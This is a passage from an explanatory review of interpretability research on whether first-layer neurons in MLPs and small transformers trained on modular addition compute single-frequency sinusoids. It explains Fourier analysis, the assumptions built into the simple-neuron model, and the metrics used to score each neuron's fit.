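# Are first-layer neurons in multilayer perceptrons mostly simple, single-feature units?

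## The task, the networks and the question

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It is made of layers of units called neurons, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. The first layer takes the network's input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks reach their answers, and one of its basic questions is what an individual neuron computes.

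In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues published *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They had trained MLPs and small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add two whole numbers, divide by a fixed number and give the remainder, a task called modular addition. In most first-layer neurons, the signal that the neuron computes from its inputs was close to a plain wave in each of the two numbers, with the same frequency in both. They call such a unit a simple neuron. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) uses this finding to describe whole groups of neurons at once. It comes from largely the same researchers and takes the simple neuron as its starting point, so it is not an independent test of the claim. Almost all the evidence concerns modular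 addition, a limit that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state themselves. One of the few exceptions is *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026), which covers the closely related task of adding lists of remainders place by place.

The claim matters because a layer of neurons is hard to interpret one unit at a time. The first layer in many of these experiments has 1,024 neurons, and each produces a value for each of 3,481 possible inputs, about 3.6 million values in total. If most neurons carry a single frequency, a researcher can sort them by frequency and describe each group with a few quantities. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* for a small network of 24 neurons, which fell into groups with the frequencies 4,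 5, 7 and 26.

This might not work, because neurons in many networks respond to several unrelated features. McCracken and colleagues list two such findings from earlier research: one unit can become active for several distinct patterns without distinguishing them, and several features can share the same set of neurons.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the products. In many networks it also adds a constant, called the bias. The result is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a fixed function to the preactivation. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and 1, and no bias, the preactivation is 4 and the neuron outputs 4. If the second weight is −1, the preactivation is −2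 and the neuron outputs 0.

The claim about simple neurons applies only to the preactivation, the number a neuron computes before ReLU. ReLU cuts off the lower part of a wave, which turns a pure wave into a mixture of several frequencies.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Most of the networks discussed here also train with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The procedure doesn't specify waves or frequencies, so any periodic structure in the final weights emerged during training.

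### Modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts again after twelve. The task is to predict (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing a + b by n, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. Several of the main experiments use n = 59, so 20 + 30 gives 50, and 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. With n = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, few enough for a researcher to run the network on all of them and record every neuron's response to each.

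The network is a classifier. For each pair it produces 59 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues train on 90% of the pairs and keep the remaining 350 or so for testing. A network that has only memorized the training pairs will fail on the others, so high test accuracy is a sign that the network has found a rule.

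Modular addition became a standard test case because of grokking, a late and sudden jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for n = 113. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. They found that 433 of the network's 512 neurons had outputs that depended mostly on one frequency, an early hint of the later claim. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, still describes modular arithmetic as an important test case, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) uses addition modulo 31 to compare training methods.

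### How the two numbers enter the network

One-hot encoding represents each input a as a list of 59 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for a. Using the plain value of a would impose a misleading order, because 58 and 0 are neighbours modulo 59 but far apart on the number line. One-hot encoding imposes no order, so the network starts with no information that 7 lies between 6 and 8, and it has to learn how the inputs are related during training.

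One-hot inputs also make a first-layer neuron easy to inspect. Multiplying a one-hot list by the neuron's weights picks out one weight, so the neuron amounts to two lookup tables of 59 entries each, one for a and one for b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives the neuron's output as max(0, U_a + V_b), where U_a is the entry for a in the first table and V_b is the entry for b in the second. The paper also proves that such neurons can solve the task when both tables are waves of the same frequency and the output weights match them. The probability of a correct answer then tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof does not address whether training produces these single-frequency neurons.

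The more common choice is a learned embedding. Each number from 0 to n − 1 has its own list of 128 values, called its embedding vector, which training adjusts together with the weights. The neurons receive the vectors for a and b, written E_a and E_b. McCracken and colleagues found that an MLP with one layer of neurons uses all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies (29 for n = 59) when its inputs are one-hot, but only a handful when it has a learned embedding. They do not know why the input makes this difference.

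Five kinds of network recur in this research. They differ in what reaches the first layer of neurons:

| Network | What each first-layer neuron receives | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot MLP | the one-hot lists for a and b, end to end | 118 |
| MLP-Add | the sum E_a + E_b | 128 |
| MLP-Concat | E_a followed by E_b | 256 |
| Constant-attention transformer | a fixed mixture of E_a and E_b | 128 |
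| Learned-attention transformer | a mixture whose proportions can depend on a and b | 128 |

The two transformers come from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Each has one block, an attention step followed by an MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the input. Normally the network calculates from the input how much to take from each position, but the constant-attention version fixes those proportions in advance. Zhong and colleagues point out that it can therefore count as an ordinary ReLU MLP. They also argue that the two versions solve the task by different methods, which they call "Pizza" and "Clock". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the methods differ.

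In the three MLPs and in the constant-attention transformer, the preactivation is always a function of a plus a function of b. This holds even with an embedding, because a weighted sum of the entries of E_a is still one number for each value of a, which makes it a lookup table. In MLP-Add the tables for a and b are identical, because the neuron applies the same weights to both vectors. The design of these networks therefore guarantees that a and b contribute separately, which is part of what makes a neuron simple, but it does not guarantee that either table looks like a wave. In the learned-attention transformer, a and b may not contribute separately, because the mixing proportions can vary with a and b, and the preactivation can then include terms that depend on both numbers jointly.

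The network needs ReLU or some other nonlinear step to solve the task, because a sum of separate contributions from a and b cannot. Suppose each answer's score were a table entry for a plus a table entry for b. Add up the scores of the correct answers over all 3,481 pairs, then do the same for the answers that are one too high. Each total contains every entry of every table exactly once, so the totals are equal. But if the network were always right, the correct answer would score higher for every pair, and the first total would be larger. The network therefore relies on the nonlinear step, which acts on the first-layer preactivations, to combine a and b.

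### The discrete Fourier transform

Researchers use the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) to check whether a table of weights is a wave. The DFT rewrites any list of n numbers as a sum of waves, each repeating a whole number of times over the list. That number is the frequency f in cos(2πfa/n).

For example, with n = 6, a neuron's table for a = 0, 1, …, 5 might read 6, 1, −3, −2, −3, 1. At these six points, the cosine of frequency 1 is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 6 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 12, and dividing by n/2 = 3 gives 4, the amount of this wave in the table. The cosine of frequency 2 is 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5, and the same steps give 2. All other components are zero, so the table is exactly 4 cos(2πa/6) + 2 cos(2π·2a/6). The variance of a wave grows with the square of its height, so heights of 4 and 2 contribute in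 the ratio 16 to 4. Frequency 1 is therefore the dominant frequency, with 80% of the variance, and frequency 2 is a secondary one. This neuron would not be simple in the strict sense, though a single wave describes it fairly well.

A wave's peak can be shifted away from a = 0, and this shift is called its phase. If every entry of the table moves one place to the right, the list becomes 1, 6, 1, −3, −2, −3. The DFT handles such shifts by measuring a sine as well as a cosine at each frequency. For frequency 1 it now gives 2 units of cosine and about 3.46 of sine, which together make a wave of the same height, 4, with its peak at a = 1.

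For n = 59 there are 29 frequencies, because a cosine of frequency 59 − f has the same values as one of frequency f at every whole number. A cosine and a sine for each frequency, plus a constant, make 59 amounts for 59 table entries, so the DFT loses no information and is not biased toward simple tables. A table of random numbers would spread its variance over all 29 frequencies, so a table with nearly all its variance in one frequency is a finding about the network.

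A preactivation depends on both a and b, so its values form an n × n grid with a row for each a and a column for each b. The two-variable DFT breaks this grid into waves cos(2π(fa + gb)/n), each with a pair of frequencies (f, g). Suppose the neuron above uses its first table for both inputs, so that its preactivation at a = 0, b = 1 is 6 + 1 = 7. The average of each row is then the table entry for a, because the entries for b add up to zero. The amounts at the pairs (f, 0) depend only on these row averages, and they are again 4 at (1, 0) and 2 at (2, 0). The columns give the same amounts at (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the amount at every other pair is zero.

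The grid of cos(2π(a + b)/6), by contrast, has the first row 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and each further row is the previous one shifted one place to the left. Every row and column averages to zero, so all the amounts at (f, 0) and (0, g) are zero and the whole wave appears at (1, 1). This is a second-order term, which depends on a and b jointly and can't be produced by adding one table for a and one for b. The two-variable DFT therefore shows which kind of signal a neuron carries.

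Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply it to each neuron's 59 × 59 grid and group neurons with the same dominant frequency into a frequency cluster. The sorting works for any neuron, simple or not, because every grid that is not constant has a frequency with the largest amount, even if it is only slightly larger than the next.

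## What the simple-neuron model assumes

A neuron counts as simple only if it matches the sum of one sinusoid in a and one sinusoid in b, with the same frequency and amplitude. Having a dominant frequency is not enough. This formula began as part of a hand-built solution to modular addition, and some of its features were chosen because they made that solution easier to build.

### A solution built by hand

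Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network has one-hot inputs, a single layer of neurons and no biases, and it squares each preactivation instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with frequency f has a cosine as its lookup table for a and another as its table for b, so its preactivation is

cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R),

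where φ_L and φ_R are the two phases. Write x for the first angle and y for the second. Squaring cos x + cos y gives

1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The useful term is cos(x + y), because it depends on a and b only through their sum. The neuron's output weight for each possible answer c is a third wave, cos(2πfc/n + φ_out). Multiplying this wave by the useful term produces, among other things,

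½ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n + φ_L + φ_R − φ_out).

Gromov sets φ_out = φ_L + φ_R, which removes the phases from the expression. At the correct answer, the expression then equals ½ for every neuron, whatever its frequency, so the neurons' contributions add up. At a wrong answer, the contributions of neurons with different frequencies largely cancel.

Every other term keeps some combination of φ_L and φ_R. Gromov draws these phases at random, so the unwanted terms nearly cancel when summed over many neurons. The solution is therefore approximate, and it improves as the layer gets wider. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) gives the same solution, again with two independent random phases for each neuron.

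Gromov also trained networks of this kind and found weights close to the constructed ones. They were periodic, and φ_L + φ_R − φ_out was strongly concentrated around zero. The trained networks needed less width than the construction to reach perfect accuracy, because training can tune the phases to cancel the unwanted terms better than chance would. Gromov shows experimentally, but does not prove, that the constructed weights also work with ReLU, though they then need more neurons to reach 100% accuracy.

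The form of the sinusoids depends on the task. Sinusoids in a itself suit plain addition, but for (a² + b²) mod n, Gromov's tables are sinusoids in a² and b². A DFT over a would spread such a table over many frequencies, even though the network works in the same way as it does for addition.

### Two definitions

McCracken and colleagues adapted the formula to networks with learned embeddings, where the contribution of a is the weighted sum of the entries of E_a. In their definition, a simple neuron has a frequency f, two shifts s_A and s_B, and a positive number α, such that

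- the contribution of a is cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n),
- the contribution of b is cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n),
- the output weight for answer c is α cos(2πf(c − s_A − s_B)/n).

Each shift is a whole number from 0 to n − 1, the input at which its wave peaks. With n = 59, a neuron with s_A = 20 and s_B = 30 responds most strongly to the pair (20, 30) and adds most to the score of answer 50. This is Gromov's rule that the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, in different notation.

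Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues keep only the preactivation. Their simple neuron is one that computes

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R),

where f is a whole number and each phase can be any angle. This definition is looser in two ways. A whole-number shift allows only 59 phases when n = 59, about 6 degrees apart, whereas the later definition allows everything in between. More importantly, it places no condition on the output weights. A layer could consist entirely of simple neurons in this sense and still get most answers wrong, if the output weights did not match the phases. The definition is enough for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who study the shapes that first-layer preactivations form, and it is also the one that bears on what first-layer neurons compute from their inputs.

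Both definitions leave out the amplitude, or height, of the waves. McCracken and colleagues write that they ignore it to keep the analysis simple and that in general it has to be included; some of their neurons have waves with heights above 2. The output weights can offset a factor common to both waves. For any positive r, ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z), so a neuron with waves three times as high and output weights a third as large makes exactly the same contribution to the logits. But rescaling the output weights cannot remove a difference in height between the wave in a and the wave in b.

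The model also omits the bias. A bias moves the whole preactivation up or down without affecting the frequency or the phases, but it changes what gets through ReLU. Without a bias, cos x + cos y is positive for about half of all input pairs. A bias of −1 reduces that to about 18%, clustered around the peak. McCracken and colleagues use a bias this way in an idealised network for moduli that split into factors, where it keeps a neuron inactive unless the answer belongs to a particular group of numbers.

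### Five assumptions in one formula

The preactivation formula combines five separate assumptions. A neuron can break any one of them and satisfy the rest, as these examples for n = 59 show:

| Assumption | Meaning | A preactivation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | a function of a plus a function of b | cos(2π·14(a + b)/59) |
| Single frequency | each function repeats at only one rate | cos(2π·14a/59) + cos(2π·5a/59), plus the same in b |
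| Shared frequency | both functions repeat at the same rate | cos(2π·14a/59) + cos(2π·5b/59) |
| Sinusoidal shape | each function is a smooth cosine | 1 where cos(2π·14a/59) is positive and −1 elsewhere, plus the same in b |
| Equal amplitudes | both waves have the same height | 3 cos(2π·14a/59) + cos(2π·14b/59) |

The assumptions of a single frequency and a sinusoidal shape are easy to confuse, because the DFT represents every shape as a mixture of sinusoids. The square wave in the table repeats at one rate, but its spectrum also has smaller components at multiples of 14, such as 42 and 70 (equivalent to 17 and 11 modulo 59). A secondary frequency can therefore mean that a neuron combines several signals, or that it carries one signal with a different shape. The second possibility deserves consideration because Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, compares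 cosine and square waves in ReLU MLPs.

There is some reason to expect equal amplitudes. If the waves have heights A and B, squaring their sum gives the useful term cos(x + y) a height of A × B. Weight decay penalises A² + B², and for a fixed penalty the product is largest when A = B. With A² + B² = 2, equal heights give a useful term of 1, while heights in the ratio 3 to 1 give only 0.6. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem about networks that separate right from wrong answers by the widest margin, and equal amplitudes appear there too. Both the theorem and the calculation above are for neurons that square their preactivations, so the assumption still needs checking for ReLU networks.

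### What the design of the network guarantees

In an MLP, additivity needs no checking, because the first layer is linear in its inputs and so always adds one table entry for a to one for b. If z(a, b) is the preactivation, this means that for any inputs a, a′, b and b′,

z(a, b) + z(a′, b′) = z(a, b′) + z(a′, b).

The restriction rules out most of the possible terms. For n = 59, the grid has 3,481 values, and its two-variable DFT has 3,481 coefficients: one constant, 58 that involve only a, 58 that involve only b, and 58 × 58 = 3,364 that involve both. The architecture of an MLP makes all 3,364 joint coefficients zero in the first layer, so the absence of these second-order terms is not evidence about what training does.

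The other four assumptions have to be tested in MLP-Concat and the one-hot MLP, because neither architecture guarantees them. A one-hot network's two tables can hold any values. With an embedding, suitable weights can also produce any table, as long as no embedding vector is a weighted sum of the others. This condition can be met because each vector has 128 entries and there are only 59 numbers to embed.

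MLP-Add is more constrained than MLP-Concat, whose tables for a and b can differ, including in phase. MLP-Add uses the same table for both inputs, so if that table is a sinusoid, then φ_L = φ_R, and the frequencies and amplitudes match too. This leaves only the single frequency and the sinusoidal shape to test. Because the table is shared, every neuron in MLP-Add also reaches its highest preactivation at a pair with a = b, where both contributions are largest.

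Learned attention removes the guarantee of additivity. Nanda and colleagues found that in their transformer, each attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side) takes a share p of its output from a and almost all the rest from b. The share depends on both inputs through an S-shaped function of C(a) − C(b), where C is a lookup table close to a wave of a single frequency. Over the range that occurs in practice, this function is nearly a straight line, so p ≈ ½ + k(C(a) − C(b)) for some constant k. The straight line explained 97.5% of the variance, and replacing the real function with it slightly improved the network's test loss.

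Now let V(a) and V(b) be what the head copies from the two inputs, in one coordinate of its output. The head produces

pV(a) + (1 − p)V(b) ≈ ½(V(a) + V(b)) + k(C(a) − C(b))(V(a) − V(b)).

The first part is additive. Multiplying out the second gives products such as C(a)V(b), which involve both inputs. If C and V are both the cosine of frequency f, these products add up to

−k cos(2πf(a + b)/n) − k cos(2πf(a − b)/n).

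The signal thus contains second-order terms before it reaches the first layer of neurons. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four heads behaved like this. The other two copied nearly the same content, but their shares moved in opposite directions, so their joint terms cancelled and together they only strengthened the embeddings.

For a learned-attention transformer, additivity needs to be tested like the other claims, and the disagreement about "Clock" and "Pizza" depends on it. In the Clock algorithm that Zhong and colleagues describe, the network multiplies the inputs during attention, and the neurons receive waves in a + b. First-layer preactivations would then be entirely second-order, and no neuron would be simple. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do find a second-order term in some first-layer neurons, but alongside plain waves in a and b of the same frequency.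 They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to turn every neuron in a cluster into a second-order one.

### Second-order terms before and after ReLU

Nanda and colleagues had earlier approximated each neuron by a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency. This polynomial includes second-order terms such as cos(2πfa/n) cos(2πfb/n) as well as the plain waves, and it explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast this description with their simple-neuron model, which has plain waves in the first layer and second-order terms only in later layers.

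The two descriptions conflict less than this suggests, because they apply to different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neuron's output after ReLU, while the simple-neuron formula describes the preactivation. ReLU creates second-order terms out of a purely additive signal, much as squaring does. For a simple neuron without a bias, the main terms of the output are

0.41 + 0.5 cos x + 0.5 cos y + 0.27 cos(x + y) + 0.27 cos(x − y),

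where x and y are the two angles as before. The plain waves account for about 74% of the output's variance, and adding the two second-order terms raises this to about 96%. A perfectly simple neuron would therefore fail the 85% criterion if the fit allowed only plain waves, and pass it comfortably with the polynomial that Nanda and colleagues used.

The result is what one would expect if most of the neurons were simple, but it does not establish that they were. Attention in the same network also supplies second-order terms, so a good fit to the output does not determine how much attention and ReLU each contribute. Measuring their separate contributions requires fitting the preactivations themselves.

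### Relabelling the inputs

Two simple neurons with different frequencies can look unrelated when their preactivations are plotted against a = 0, 1, 2 and so on. McCracken and colleagues remove the difference by reordering the inputs, which they call remapping. One neuron they plot, from an MLP with n = 59, has frequency 14. Its wave advances 14/59 of a cycle, almost a quarter, from each input to the next, so the plot jumps up and down.

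The solution is to visit the inputs in steps of some size d, chosen so that each step moves the wave by only 1/59 of a cycle. For this, 14d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. The step d = 38 works, because 14 × 38 = 532 = 9 × 59 + 1. If a = 38x, the wave becomes

cos(2π·14·38x/59) = cos(2π·9x + 2πx/59) = cos(2πx/59),

since 9x is a whole number of full turns. The first few values, for a wave with phase 0, show the effect:

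| Position x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave at a = x (usual order) | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.99 | −0.24 | 0.95 |
| Input a = 38x mod 59 | 0 | 38 | 17 | 55 | 34 |
| Wave at that input (new order) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The same relabelling applies to the input b, with b = 38y. Since a + b = 38(x + y) modulo 59, the relabelled task is still modular addition. The phases do not change, and the full preactivation becomes cos(2πx/59 + φ_L) + cos(2πy/59 + φ_R). A neuron with frequency 5 takes the same form with a step of 12, since 5 × 12 = 60 = 59 + 1. After relabelling, simple neurons from different clusters or networks differ only in their phases and any amplitude and bias.

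McCracken and colleagues did this for three neurons, one from an MLP and one from each type of transformer, holding b at 5 and varying a. After relabelling, all three had frequency 1 and looked alike. Their printed formula mistakenly swaps d and its inverse. Taken literally, it turns frequency 14 into 14² = 196, which is equivalent to 19 modulo 59, instead of 1.

When f and n share a factor, no step d makes f × d leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n, so we first divide both numbers by their greatest common factor. For n = 66 and f = 12, that factor is 6, which leaves 11 and 2. The wave repeats every 11 inputs, and the step is 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. After relabelling, the wave makes one cycle over 11 positions, and each position stands for six of the original inputs.

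Relabelling makes neurons comparable, but it cannot make a neuron simple, because it only rearranges the neuron's spectrum. With the step 38, each frequency g becomes 38g modulo 59. This moves frequency 14 to 1 but frequency 5 to 13, so a network with several clusters needs a separate relabelling for each cluster. A neuron that mixes frequencies 14 and 28 becomes one that mixes 1 and 2, and each component keeps its share of the neuron's variance.

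## Measuring how closely each neuron fits

A neuron's variance share, the fraction of its variance at its strongest frequency, is a convenient first measure of how closely it fits the simple-neuron formula.

### From a trained network to a score

The full measurement takes seven steps:

1. Run the network on all n² pairs and store each first-layer neuron's preactivations as an n × n table.
2. Remove dead neurons, which never produce a noticeable output.
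3. Subtract the average from each table.
4. Apply the two-variable DFT and add up the variance at each frequency.
5. Take the frequency with the most variance as the dominant one, and divide its variance by the total. This gives the variance share.
6. Fit one sinusoid in a and one in b at that frequency, and compute how well they match the table.
7. Report the distribution of the scores over all neurons and over many training runs.

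In step 2, McCracken and colleagues delete every neuron whose preactivation stays below 0.01 on all pairs. After ReLU, such a neuron outputs almost nothing. But its table still has a dominant frequency, and the variance share ignores scale, so without this step a dead neuron would count as much as an active one.

Step 3 removes the effect of the bias. The function cos x + cos y has a variance of 1, and a bias of −1 adds 1 to the average squared preactivation. If the constant counted as a component, a perfectly simple neuron with this bias would score only 50%.

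In an MLP, step 4 needs only the row and column averages of the table, since the preactivation has no joint terms. In a transformer with learned attention, it needs the full table. The joint terms are then best listed separately, because a neuron that computes cos(2πf(a + b)/n) has all its variance at one frequency but is not simple.

The usual score for step 6 is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than a constant.

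If the fit can choose the height and phase of both waves freely, R² equals the variance share in an MLP and adds no new information. Waves with different whole-number frequencies are orthogonal over the full grid, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The best fit at frequency f therefore reproduces the part of the table at that frequency and leaves the rest as error.

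The two scores differ when the fit has less freedom. If the fit must give both waves the same height, a neuron whose waves have heights A and B gets an R² of (A + B)²/(2(A² + B²)), which is 0.8 for heights of 3 and 1. If it must also give both waves the same phase, a neuron whose waves have equal heights but phases that differ by δ gets (1 + cos δ)/2, which is 0.5 when δ is a quarter of a cycle. The formula that McCracken and colleagues print for MLP neurons has a single phase for both inputs, but their MLPs receive concatenated embeddings, and in such networks the two phases often differ. The very high R² they find in first layers suggests their fits allowed two phases.

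Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues warn that noisy activations make direct sinusoid fitting unreliable. They instead assume the simple-neuron formula and estimate the phases from the input pair with the highest activation, or from the activation's centre of mass. Because this method assumes the formula, it can't test it. Noise is also a less serious problem once the DFT has supplied the frequency, because the fit is then a linear problem with one exact solution. Noise still lowers R², but it can't make the search settle on a wrong answer.

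A high score means little without a chance level to compare it with. If the 59 entries of a table were independent draws from a normal distribution, the strongest frequency would carry about 14% of the variance on average. The chance level can be much higher with a learned embedding, which often contains only a handful of frequencies, because a neuron can mix only those frequencies. If an embedding had four equally strong frequencies, and a neuron with random weights used the same table for both inputs, the strongest frequency would carry about 52% of the variance on average.

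Step 7 matters because an average can hide a minority of very different neurons. If 90% of a layer's neurons have a variance share of 99% and the rest have 20%, the average is about 91%, the same as in a layer where every neuron has 91%. Also, 512 neurons from a single training run are much weaker evidence than 512 neurons from many runs, because all neurons in a network share one embedding and one training history.

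### Three scores compared

Much of the research on modular addition uses a different score, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which comes from physics. Gromov introduced it here as a single number for a whole layer's weights, to follow during training, and found that it starts to rise sharply around the onset of grokking. *To grok or not to grok* computes it for each neuron. If p_g is the fraction of a table's variance at frequency g, then

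IPR = Σ p_g².

The IPR is 1 for a pure sinusoid and 1/29, or about 0.03, for a table with equal variance at all 29 frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives the general version, which allows other whole-number powers above 1 in place of the square, and averages it over all neurons.

The variance share can look reassuring even when a secondary frequency is easy to see in the spectrum. A secondary frequency with a fifth of the main amplitude has 0.04 times the main variance, which leaves a variance share of 1/1.04, or 96%. For a neuron with one secondary frequency, the two scores are:

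| Secondary amplitude, relative to the main one | Variance share | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 99% | 0.98 |
| one fifth | 96% | 0.93 |
| one third | 90% | 0.82 |
| one half | 80% | 0.68 |
| equal | 50% | 0.50 |

IPR also depends on how the remaining variance is distributed. A neuron with a variance share of 50% has an IPR of 0.50 if the other half is at a single frequency, but 0.26 if it is spread evenly over the remaining 28 frequencies. A neuron with a variance share of 70% and a diffuse remainder also has an IPR of about 0.50, so IPR is hard to interpret alone.

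The differences are larger for neurons that break other parts of the simple-neuron formula. The next table gives scores for the five examples from the discussion of the formula's assumptions, all with n = 59. The R² values come from a fit with one frequency, equal heights and free phases. Each IPR value is the average over the neuron's two input tables.

| Preactivation | Variance share | R² | IPR |
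|---|---|---|---|
| a wave of frequency 14 in a + b | 100% | 0 | no separate tables |
| frequencies 14 and 5 in both inputs | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| frequency 14 in a, frequency 5 in b | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| a square wave of frequency 14 in both inputs | 81% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| frequency 14 in both inputs, with heights 3 and 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 1 |

The neuron with different frequencies for a and b gets a perfect score on IPR, because IPR is calculated separately for each table. The neuron with unequal heights gets a perfect score on the variance share, and so does the purely joint wave if variance at the joint terms counts towards frequency 14. The restricted R² drops for all five neurons, but it doesn't distinguish between the causes. For example, a wave of the wrong shape and a pair of unequal waves score almost the same. Reporting the variance share alongside it would separate these two cases.

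Published IPR values are also hard to compare because they depend on how Fourier components are counted. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the hand-built sinusoidal solution an IPR of 1, which requires treating the sine and cosine of a frequency as one component. If they are counted separately, a pure wave scores between 0.5 and 1 depending on its phase, and 0.75 on average. With the complex DFT, which lists each frequency twice, a pure wave scores 0.5.

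*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grok with networks that learn steadily. Its heatmaps suggest that each neuron responds mainly to the sine and cosine of one frequency, but the mean IPRs are only 0.43 and 0.53. If the IPR counts sines and cosines separately, that would explain part of the shortfall. A minority of neurons with very low scores could also contribute, but the mean alone can't reveal them.

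The average IPR of random weights also depends on the modulus. If the sine and cosine of each frequency count as one component, the average is about 0.07 for n = 59. It rises to 0.33 for n = 11, which has only five frequencies and which *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses in an experiment on sums of four numbers.

### The effect of width

McCracken and colleagues tested how the fit changes with the number of neurons. They used n = 59 and three architectures with one layer of neurons: an MLP with a learned embedding, the constant-attention transformer and the learned-attention transformer. For each architecture, they trained 500 networks at each of four widths from 512 to 16,384 neurons, 6,000 in total. They kept only the networks with practically perfect accuracy and removed the dead neurons. They then fitted the preactivations with a single sine and, separately, with a sum of two sines of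 different frequencies.

By the same orthogonality argument, adding a second sine to the fit raises R² by exactly the secondary frequency's share of the variance. For a neuron whose secondary frequency has a fifth of the main amplitude, R² would rise from 0.96 to 1.

Secondary frequencies were most common in the narrower networks, and a single sine described the preactivations increasingly well as the layers became wider. But McCracken and colleagues conclude that a single-frequency fit works well for the vast majority of neurons in all three architectures.

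With so many runs, the trend is unlikely to come from a few unusual sets of starting weights. The learning rate and weight decay were the same at every width within each architecture, so neither can explain the trend. Comparisons between architectures are less reliable, because the transformers had ten times the weight decay of the MLPs. The accuracy filter limits the result to networks that solved the task.

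The experiment doesn't show why width helps, but the number of frequencies may contribute. McCracken and colleagues also report that networks with more neurons tend to learn fewer frequencies, although this depends on the training settings and they don't fully understand it. With fewer frequencies in the embedding, a neuron has fewer to mix, and the variance share expected by chance also rises. For a neuron with random weights and a shared table, that share is 46% with five frequencies and 61% with three.

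The modulus can also make a good fit automatic. For n = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that R² in MLPs was much closer to 1 for neurons with frequency 22 or 33 than for most others. They attribute this to these frequencies dividing the modulus, which lets the network sort the inputs into exact groups. Another, simpler reason is that a wave of frequency 22 repeats every three inputs, and any table that repeats every three inputs is a constant plus a sinusoid of that frequency. The same holds for frequency 33, which repeats every two inputs. A high R² at these frequencies is therefore weaker evidence that training favours sinusoids. A prime modulus such as 59 avoids the problem.

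### Single-frequency neurons as numerical integration

A separate group, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), measured the variance share directly in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* and used it to explain what the layer does. They studied the constant-attention transformer with n = 59 and 512 neurons. Its attention gives E_a and E_b equal weight, so each neuron has the same table for both inputs, as in MLP-Add, although the model is not a plain MLP.

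In their main network, the dominant frequency accounted for more than 96% of the preactivation variance for most neurons. The network used four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22), so the comparable chance level is about 52%. They then trained 150 more networks with different starting weights and different training pairs. Across all 151 networks, the dominant frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variance for most neurons.

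The output weights followed the same pattern. For most neurons in the main network, a single frequency accounted for over 98% of the variance in the output weights, and it was almost always the neuron's dominant input frequency. Excluding neurons whose largest component was the constant, the dominant input and output frequencies matched for every neuron in 100 of the 151 networks. In another 27 networks, fewer than ten neurons had a mismatch.

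These regularities make it possible to describe a whole cluster with one formula. Write w for 2πf/n. Since both inputs share a phase φ, the preactivation is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The factor 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the cluster, so only φ distinguishes one neuron from another. Yip and colleagues also found that the phase of the output weights is almost exactly 2φ, in line with Gromov's phase rule. Apart from the common factor, a neuron with phase φ therefore adds

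h(φ) = ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c. If the common factor is negative, the sign inside ReLU flips, but the argument below still works.

The cluster adds up h at the phases of all its neurons. Numerical integration works the same way: to estimate the area under a curve, one measures the curve's height at many points, multiplies each height by the width of a strip, and adds up the rectangles. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the size of its weights determines the width. The exact area is

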